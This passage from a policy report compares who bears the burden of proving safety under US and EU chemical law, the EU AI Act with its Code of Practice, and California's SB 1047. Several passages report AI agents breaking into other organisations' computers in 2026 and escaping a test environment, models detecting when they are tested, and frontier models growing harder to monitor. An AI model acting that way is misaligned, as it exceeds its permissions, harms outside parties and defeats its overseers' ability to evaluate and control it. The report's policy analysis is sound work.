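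Companies also can no longer begin producing a new chemical until EPA has made a finding about its risk. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the chemical may present such a risk, or EPA has too little information to tell, the agency must impose restrictions, which can include a ban until the company supplies test results. This is close to affirmative safety, although companies still don't have to submit a standard set of tests when they notify EPA of a new chemical.

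The reform still required EPA to prove that a chemical already on the market is dangerous, but it set deadlines for the agency's decisions. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), EPA finished the initial planning for the first ten chemicals on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines.

EPA has also been slow with new chemicals. GAO found that of the reviews EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically finished less than 10 per cent within 90 days. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* reports that an industry tracker put the figure at 28 of 399, or 7 per cent, in August 2023. By mid-2026 EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of notices but was falling further behind on its legal deadlines overall, according to Mondaq's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

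EPA's inspector general found that the agency had too few staff to finish the reviews on time, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. Kyla Bennett of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which supports government whistleblowers, blames both staffing and companies for the delays. She told Chemical Processing that 36 scientists were handling all the notices, and that for some chemicals the scientists received only a name and a summary of one industry study.

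Richard Engler, a chemist who testified to the Senate for an industry coalition in March 2026, blamed the delays on the wording of the law, not on missing data, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Because EPA must act if a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, he said, it restricts the vast majority of new chemicals, including some that meet its own standard for safer ingredients. A "cannot rule out" rule for AI could go wrong in the same way if it covered every leading model.

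Delay does harm, as it does with drug approval. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, told Congress that 70 per cent of the members it surveyed had launched products outside the United States because of the reviews, according to Manufacturing Dive. In a survey by another trade association, SOCMA (2026), more than 60 per cent of respondents reported reviews lasting over a year and 70 per cent said they had cancelled projects. Both groups were lobbying for changes to the law, and companies with no complaint may have been less likely to answer. The figures are good evidence that delays have stopped some projects, but not of how many useful chemicals the country lost.

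### Attempts to change the Act again

In September 2025 EPA proposed to go back to judging the risk of each use of an existing chemical separately, instead of making one finding for the whole chemical as it had since 2021. Republicans in Congress then drafted broader changes. A House draft from January 2026 would revise many parts of the Act, while a Senate draft from February concentrates on new chemicals (Marrapese, 2026, *Proposed TSCA Amendments*).

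According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), the House draft would let EPA find that a new chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if the risk is "more likely than not" to occur. If EPA saw a 30 per cent chance that a solvent was dangerous, it would probably have to act under the present law but could not under the draft. By the earlier calculation about courts, a 50 per cent threshold makes sense if wrongly restricting a safe chemical is as bad as wrongly allowing a dangerous one.

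Under the House draft, EPA could also choose whether to restrict a chemical after finding a risk, and could exempt chemicals that another developed country had approved. The Senate draft would replace a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with one that it "is not likely to", according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. It would also exempt some chemicals that are even slightly less toxic than one already on sale, though the older chemical may have been sold since before 1976 without any review.

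Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the Senate that some provisions would help but others could keep the agency from getting the data it needs. She said about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in a year. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

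Congress postponed the changes and extended EPA's power to charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After the November elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Congress might still renew the fees before the session ended but was unlikely to change the Act more substantially.

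Meanwhile, the courts have made it harder to restrict existing chemicals. In 2024 EPA banned 40 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent that has killed people who used it to strip paint, and set strict workplace rules for 13 others. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the asbestos ban, struck down this rule too. According to National Law Review's *What’s Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026), this was the first court ruling on the substance of the reformed provisions for existing chemicals, and followed a ten-year process at EPA.

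The court held that EPA should have judged each use separately. It also found that the agency had ignored some studies and the protective equipment that many workers wear, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*. In National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026), lawyers at Bergeson & Campbell, which advises chemical companies, called the decision the most influential on the Act since the asbestos case.

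In 2024 EPA had also issued a new ban on several uses of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos. Industry groups said the ban went too far, while unions and health groups said it did not go far enough. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. "We require evidence," the court wrote, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026). This time the challengers had failed to meet a burden of proof, so the ban survived without the court deciding whether EPA had met its own.

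### REACH

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in June 2007. Earlier European law required tests of new chemicals but left about 100,000 older ones on the market with little testing, which gave companies a reason to keep using the old ones. REACH covers both old and new chemicals under the principle of "no data, no market".

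A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). It submits a dossier on the substance's properties, hazards and uses, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, it generally also has to assess the risks and explain how users can control them. Companies that make the same substance share test results, which spreads the cost. The deadlines for registering older substances fell between 2010 and 2018, with the largest volumes due first.

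European law also lets a company proceed if it hears no objection within three weeks, but only after it has submitted a full dossier. During those weeks, ECHA checks that the dossier is complete but does not judge the quality of its data.

**Evaluation.** ECHA later examines some dossiers in detail and can demand missing tests. The law first required it to check at least 5 per cent of dossiers, and the European Commission has since raised that minimum to 20 per cent. National authorities also investigate substances that worry them.

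In the EU, companies need authorisation to use some of the most dangerous substances, such as certain carcinogens, after a set date. An applicant has to show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. A company can therefore be refused for failing to rule out a safer substitute. In the asbestos case the burden of proof was on the regulator, and EPA lost because it had not ruled out lighter measures.

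**Restriction.** Officials can limit or ban any substance, but they must first show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The EU has adopted eleven restrictions since 2022, covering hundreds of substances, and six more are in the final stages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan*. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner on toxic substances, says a restriction can come more than ten years after the first concern about a substance. He adds that companies sometimes replace a restricted substance with a similar but less studied one.

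By the last deadline in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances in nearly 90,000 dossiers. Around that time, ECHA found missing or inadequate data in roughly seven in ten of the dossiers it checked in detail. It often picked dossiers that already looked weak, so the share across all dossiers was probably lower. In a wider screening of dossiers for the highest-volume substances, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment classed about a third as non-compliant and found many others too complex to classify quickly.

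The European Commission had planned to fix some of these weaknesses in a full revision of REACH. Its internal scrutiny board gave the plans a negative opinion in September 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission said it would not propose the revision for now, according to El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026). REACH remains fully in force. The Commission appears to have dropped a plan to register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, but it can still change technical annexes, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). One possible change would account for people's exposure to many chemicals at once.

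### The two systems side by side

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, new chemicals, 1976–2016 | The company sends what it has, and EPA has to find a reason to act | EPA needs some basis for concern | EPA | Production starts after 90 days |
| US, new chemicals, since 2016 | The company, which EPA can order to run tests | Enough for EPA to find an unreasonable risk unlikely, or to set restrictions | EPA | Production waits |
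| US, existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | EPA | Substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk, and that no lighter measure would be enough | EPA, then the courts | Sale continues |
| US, existing chemicals, since 2016 | EPA, which can order companies to run tests | Substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk | EPA, then the courts | Sale continues |
| REACH registration | The company | A complete dossier, with more data for larger volumes | ECHA, which checks quality later if at all | No dossier, no sale |
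| REACH authorisation | The company | Adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no suitable alternative | The European Commission, with advice from ECHA | Use stops after a set date, unless the company has applied in time |
| REACH restriction | National authorities or ECHA | An unacceptable risk | The European Commission and member states | Use continues |

Both systems split the burden of proof between companies and regulators. Europe requires companies to provide data before sale but leaves officials to prove most dangers afterwards. America now requires an official finding for new chemicals but not for old ones.

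### Data, paperwork and reviewers

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on companies can point to how much more data REACH collected. Under the 1976 Act, EPA required tests on fewer than 200 existing chemicals in about 25 years, while REACH brought in dossiers on 21,500 substances in 11 years. Even if only a third of those dossiers were adequate, that would be about 7,000. The comparison somewhat overstates REACH's advantage, because companies could reuse old results or draw conclusions from similar substances, and because American companies volunteered data on about 2,200 high-volume chemicals under a programme that began in 1998. Still, the gap is so large that the difference in who bears the burden very probably explains much of it.

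Critics can answer that the rule required companies to submit a dossier, and they did. A company whose registration has gaps can usually stay on the market while ECHA asks for more information, so it seldom loses sales because of poor data. A law would have the same flaw if it required an AI developer to submit a safety case but let the release go ahead once the regulator had checked that no chapter was missing. A regulator could check more dossiers and withdraw permission from companies with serious gaps, but both need expert staff.

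The number of reviewers seems to matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an agency has 36 scientists who can each complete ten reviews a year, and companies send it 500 notices a year. It falls 140 reviews behind every year. If companies may proceed when the agency doesn't respond, 140 chemicals a year go on sale without a proper review, and the public bears the risk. If production has to wait for a finding, the queue reaches 420 after three years, or 14 months' work, and companies and their customers bear the delay.

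Fourteen more scientists would solve the problem of delayed reviews, whether companies or regulators had to prove safety. But after EPA drafted a plan to improve its reviews in 2024, GAO found in *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* that the agency had not identified the resources it needed. A government that required AI developers to prove safety but didn't fund reviewers would probably face the same delays, and then the same pressure to relax the law.

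A rule that covers only new products favours old ones. The 1976 Act let existing chemicals stay on the market without testing, and even now a new chemical must wait for a safety finding while an untested older alternative stays on sale. An AI law that applied only to future models would favour older ones in the same way. REACH avoided much of this by setting deadlines for registering existing substances, though registering them all took 11 years.

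### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Laboratories in many countries follow the same standard guidelines for testing whether a substance irritates skin or damages DNA, and governments accept each other's results. A common way to set a limit for people is to divide the highest dose that did not harm animals by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If the highest dose that did not harm rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5.

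AI testing is less settled than chemical testing. Evaluators don't agree on which tests to run, and nobody knows how much to adjust laboratory results for real use. Some AI models can also now detect when they are being tested, which chemicals can't. The European Chemicals Agency could check dossiers against a list of required studies, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide which studies to require while judging its first cases.

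Safety evidence also lasts much longer for a chemical than for an AI model. Benzene made in 2027 will be the same molecule as benzene made in 1976, so a good study of it stays useful for decades, and companies can share the cost. An AI developer may update its model every few weeks, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, so earlier evidence may no longer apply. A competitor also can't use that evidence to show that its own model is safe.

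Regulators can measure exposure to a chemical by sampling the air in a factory or testing workers' blood. They can estimate the risk from the chemical's toxicity and how much of it reaches people, and reduce that risk with ventilation or gloves. AI has no obvious unit of exposure, because millions of people could use a model harmlessly while one person could use it to help make a weapon. Chemicals can be misused too, but most of the harm that chemical laws address comes from ordinary use, which is easier to predict.

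The volume thresholds in REACH are fairly similar to training compute thresholds for AI. Tonnage is easy to measure before anyone knows how dangerous a substance is, but a very toxic substance can do serious harm in tiny amounts. European law partly addresses this by letting officials restrict a dangerous substance at any volume. Regulators using a compute threshold for AI would need a similar power to restrict small models that turn out to be dangerous.

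The burden of proving safety is easier to apply to AI in one respect, because chemical regulators face tens of thousands of substances, while a rule limited to frontier models might cover 20 a year. But reviewing each model would be much harder than reviewing the average chemical notice, and an AI regulator would still have to recruit people who understand the models and pay enough to keep them.

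## How far the EU AI Act requires proof of safety

The EU's AI Act requires companies to produce evidence before sale, as REACH does for chemicals, but it lets most of them judge that evidence themselves. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

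The Act regulates high-risk systems according to their use, such as ranking job applicants. It has separate rules that apply to the most powerful general-purpose models however customers use them. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. In 2023, Accountable Tech and its partners wanted to ban both.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must show

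Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and migration control. AI that serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device or a lift, is also high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to check that product.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal text with the July changes. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to do the following before the sale:

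- Under Article 9, it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them as far as is technically feasible. It tests the software against measures and thresholds that it fixed beforehand.
- Under Article 11, it writes technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Under Article 17, it sets up a quality management system covering design, testing, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers.
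- Under Article 43, it completes a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- Under Articles 47 to 49, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and registers the software in an EU database.

The provider must keep its documents for ten years and demonstrate compliance if national authorities demand it. The provider therefore bears the burden of production, which Article 17 extends to some operational evidence.

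The Act is much vaguer about how strong the evidence must be. Article 9 requires precautions such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but sets no risk threshold or required level of confidence in that judgment.

Suppose the company decides that its software's shortlisting rate for women may be at most five percentage points below the rate for men. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the software shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women. The three-point gap is within the limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one point in women's favour to about seven in men's, so the company has not ruled out a gap above the limit. The Act does not settle whether such a result is sufficient. A rival could choose a limit of ten points, although thresholds must be appropriate to the system's purpose and an authority could object to a lax one.

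### Who checks the provider's work

For recruitment software and almost every other use in Annex III, the company judges its own evidence. Article 43(2) prescribes an internal check without a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products. In that check, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies its own quality management system, reads its documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and verifies its design process.

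Some providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A company selling a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, must use one unless it has fully applied official technical standards. For a medical device, the AI requirements become part of the outside assessment that medical device law already requires. A notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, and each certificate expires after four or five years at most. For these systems the rule works much like premarket approval, except that the provider usually chooses its assessor.

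Technical standards are late. If they are still missing when the high-risk rules take effect, the maker of a face recognition system will need an assessment by a notified body, which is an outside assessor. The maker of recruitment software will still assess its own product, without a standard that explains the requirements. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses if self-assessment proves too weak.

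A provider may also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to record its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it would probably not help the recruitment company.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a model above the threshold described earlier, 10^25 FLOP, as a model "with systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the Commission under Article 52 that it is an exception. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. If the Commission finds the provider's arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

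On this question, the Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to convince the Commission. A developer that fails only takes on extra duties and may still release the model.

Article 55 sets out those duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

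The Commission expects providers to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These risks resemble those listed by Wasil and colleagues, but without their numerical limits.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and evaluate the model itself under Article 92, for example when the documents are not enough. Under Article 93, it can also ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

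The powers are a real change. By May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to one of its models.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act does not require a provider to wait for an evaluation or for anyone's consent. The Commission must evaluate a model and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand that the provider reduce a systemic risk. The Commission therefore bears most of the burden of proof when it wants to stop a model on safety grounds.

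The Commission can also act without showing that a model is dangerous, because a provider that has not properly assessed its model has broken Article 55. It would still have to show that the assessment was inadequate, which is difficult while experts disagree about what counts as adequate.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so the Act provides for a code of practice to explain how to comply with it. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that only providers of models with systemic risk need that chapter. The chapters on transparency and copyright are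 relevant to every provider of a general-purpose model.

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks, partly through tests. Under Commitment 4 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), it must specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

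Under the detailed measures, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, normally based on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess the model, restrict it or keep it off the market.

The size of the margin can determine whether a developer may proceed. In the trial described earlier, a model raised novices' success at a dangerous task by an estimated 12 percentage points, and the limit was 20. A margin of five points would lower the limit to 15 and allow the developer to proceed, while a margin of ten would lower it to 10 and require the developer to stop. The Code calls for an appropriate margin but lets the developer choose the number.

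Under the Code, some uncertainty about risk also means more work for the developer. In many cases, *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler ones. A developer must therefore show that a model is weak before doing less work on it.

Before release, the signatory must write a Model Report justifying in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, describing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explaining how it made the decision. This is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. The company must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 working days later if it submits an interim report on time. The AI Office is therefore not guaranteed any time to review the report before release,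 whereas even REACH gives its agency three weeks with a dossier before a company can proceed.

Signatories have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, and need not publish summaries of their framework and report for it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices and has the same weakness, because the new assessment relies on the old one and can inherit its errors.

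The testing organisation METR (2025) describes what a company's framework should contain under the Code and California's law on frontier models. It reads the Code as requiring companies to explain how they will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which range from identifying risks to securing the model. The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR takes to mean that companies should match and exceed the best existing practice.

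Commitment 4 centres on defining acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low scores for this, which suggests that the companies had a long way to go when the Code appeared.

### What signing changes

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

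Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, in its first formal requests, expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be following all three of its chapters in some other way.

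The Code's most important addition to Article 55 is the promise not to proceed while the risks are unacceptable. A company could withdraw its signature, much as Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in 2026, but it would then have to defend a different method of complying to the Commission. This makes the promise harder to abandon than a purely voluntary one.

The promise still depends on the judgement of the signatory, which writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. A company under commercial pressure could set criteria that its next model would only just meet, and the AI Office would have to argue afterwards that they were too loose.

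### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
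| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

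The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

A high-risk system already on the market before the Act's duties take effect for its type is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities get less favourable treatment. A company that sells recruitment software in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years, while a competitor that enters the market a month later would have to meet them all. The American chemicals law of 1976 also favoured existing products.

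The amendments also moved machinery to a different part of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). An AI safety component in an industrial robot, for example, will come under machinery law, and most of the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply to it directly.

Some EU governments are not ready to judge providers' evidence of safety. Sixteen member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities, and six of those still had not chosen one in November 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). If providers assessed themselves and no authority inspected their work, their mistakes would go undetected until somebody complained.

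### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules.

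OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

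Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack to its own agents. A duty to report incidents is therefore limited by what the companies themselves know.

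Virkkunen also said that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Code contains that commitment, with exceptions, but Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation without specifying that outsiders must do it. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore dispute her reading.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more cautious on 9 November, saying that requests for information were the first step and that formal investigations could follow. The Commission does not appear to have announced any decision or fine against a model provider under the Act by early December 2026.

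On 2 December, as the ban on non-consensual sexual images began, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about so-called nudification apps. It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Three campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. In a letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on compute use and test results.

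### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The incidents of 2026 may fall outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exemption puts the testing of models outside the Commission's authority.

The lawyers have a good argument when the model is a research prototype, as the main model in the Hugging Face breach was. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release that one. Article 2(6) also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, but that exemption fits less well because OpenAI develops models to sell products.

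The Commission could reply that the exemption should not protect tests on a model that customers can already use, because it ends when a company puts the model on the market. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. Its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that a company can't ignore what happened during development once it decides to sell.

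Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The agents reached real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An escape from an isolated test environment does not easily fit that definition.

Some lawyers read the Act as letting a developer train a dangerous model and run it inside the company without having to give the AI Office any evidence about it, as long as the model never reaches the market. A court may have to decide whether they are right. Even if they are, other European laws, such as those on computer crime and data protection, would still apply to a breach.

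### Affirmative safety or ordinary product law

| Part of the Act | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, internal check | The provider | Enough to show compliance and an "acceptable" remaining risk, with no number | The provider, and a national authority if it inspects | No lawful sale until the provider has finished its own check |
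| High-risk system, outside check | The provider | The same | A notified body | No certificate, no sale |
| Contesting the systemic risk label | The provider | Well-substantiated arguments | The Commission | The model keeps the label |
| Model with systemic risk, Article 55 | The provider | State-of-the-art evaluation, with no stated limit on risk | The provider first, the Commission afterwards | Release goes ahead |
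| Model with systemic risk, under the Code | The signatory | Risk within its own criteria, with a margin | The signatory first, the Commission afterwards | The signatory holds the model back |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems resemble affirmative safety. The provider must produce positive evidence before sale, and selling without it is illegal even if the system never hurts anybody. The resemblance is weakest in who reviews the evidence. Wasil and colleagues want a regulator to do it, but under the Act the maker of recruitment software reviews its own. For general-purpose models, the Act itself doesn't block a release when the evidence is inconclusive.

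Some see the AI Act as ordinary product law. Its CE mark, technical standards and notified bodies all come from the system the EU uses for lifts and toys, and most of the Act's duties begin when a product reaches the market. Makers of lifts and toys have had to show compliance before sale for decades, so European product law already contained a mild form of affirmative safety, and requiring companies to produce evidence was not a radical step.

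The description of the Act as product law fits high-risk systems well but general-purpose models poorly. A toy maker can test a toy for a known use against a detailed standard, while the provider of a frontier model must consider harms to society from uses it did not choose and has no European standard to follow yet. Supervision of these models is more like bank supervision, in which an expert authority examines how a company manages its risks and demands changes.

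A fairly small amendment would bring the rules for frontier models much closer to affirmative safety. It could require developers to submit the Model Report 60 days before release and forbid release until the AI Office accepted it. If 20 models a year needed review, three or four would be under review at any time, and the Office would need enough specialists to examine that many at once. The amendment would still not cover a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face breach unless legislators also narrowed the research exemption.

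## Who must prove what under American and Chinese rules

The EU and the American states that have passed frontier AI laws let developers release a frontier model without prior approval. In 2024 California's legislature tried to demand more from developers with a bill called SB 1047. Legislators revised the bill repeatedly, which changed what a developer would have had to show.

### SB 1047 from version to version

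As introduced by state senator Scott Wiener on 7 February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

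The bill offered a shortcut for weaker models. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a determination. This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, but small increases in ability could not build up from one model to the next, because each new model had to score below the one it was compared with.

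The developer had to certify its determination to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the weights from theft, could shut the model down promptly and followed a written safety protocol. It had to hold off on training only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination.

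The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, complained that laws like SB 1047 demand assurance of "zero possibility" that a model has hazardous capabilities. Even the bill's first version required less. A developer had only to exclude the possibility "reasonably", and one that could not do so could still proceed with safeguards. The test was still strict, since a model could fail if it might come close to having a dangerous ability.

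In April the California Legislature amended its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) to rename the determination a "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate, because the determination excused the developer from the other duties and had never been a permit to train.

Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, was dissatisfied with both routes. A developer that claimed an exemption in good faith, on reasonable but mistaken grounds, would not have broken the law. Under the other route, California's attorney general would have had to prove that the developer's protocol did not provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Weil expected this to be extraordinarily difficult when nobody had yet thought of a better safety strategy.

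The California Legislature then loosened the exemption's standard from requiring a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to requiring it to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked one. Legislators later dropped the exemption, which left the safety protocol as the main place where a developer had to show anything.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the July version prohibited developers from offering a model for commercial or public use if the risk was present, but that it did not mention private use. The firm could not tell how the restriction would affect models that companies kept in-house.

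In August, after Anthropic and others asked for changes, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They also removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm happened. The final bill still banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly outside audits.

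Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### One developer under three wordings

Suppose a developer has trained the most capable model so far and so can't use the benchmark shortcut. Suppose an ability counts as hazardous if it raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 20 percentage points. The developer runs the trial described earlier and finds an increase of 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 22.

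Under the February wording, the developer can't make a positive safety determination, because the interval includes increases above 20. It can release the model only with the required safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk remains.

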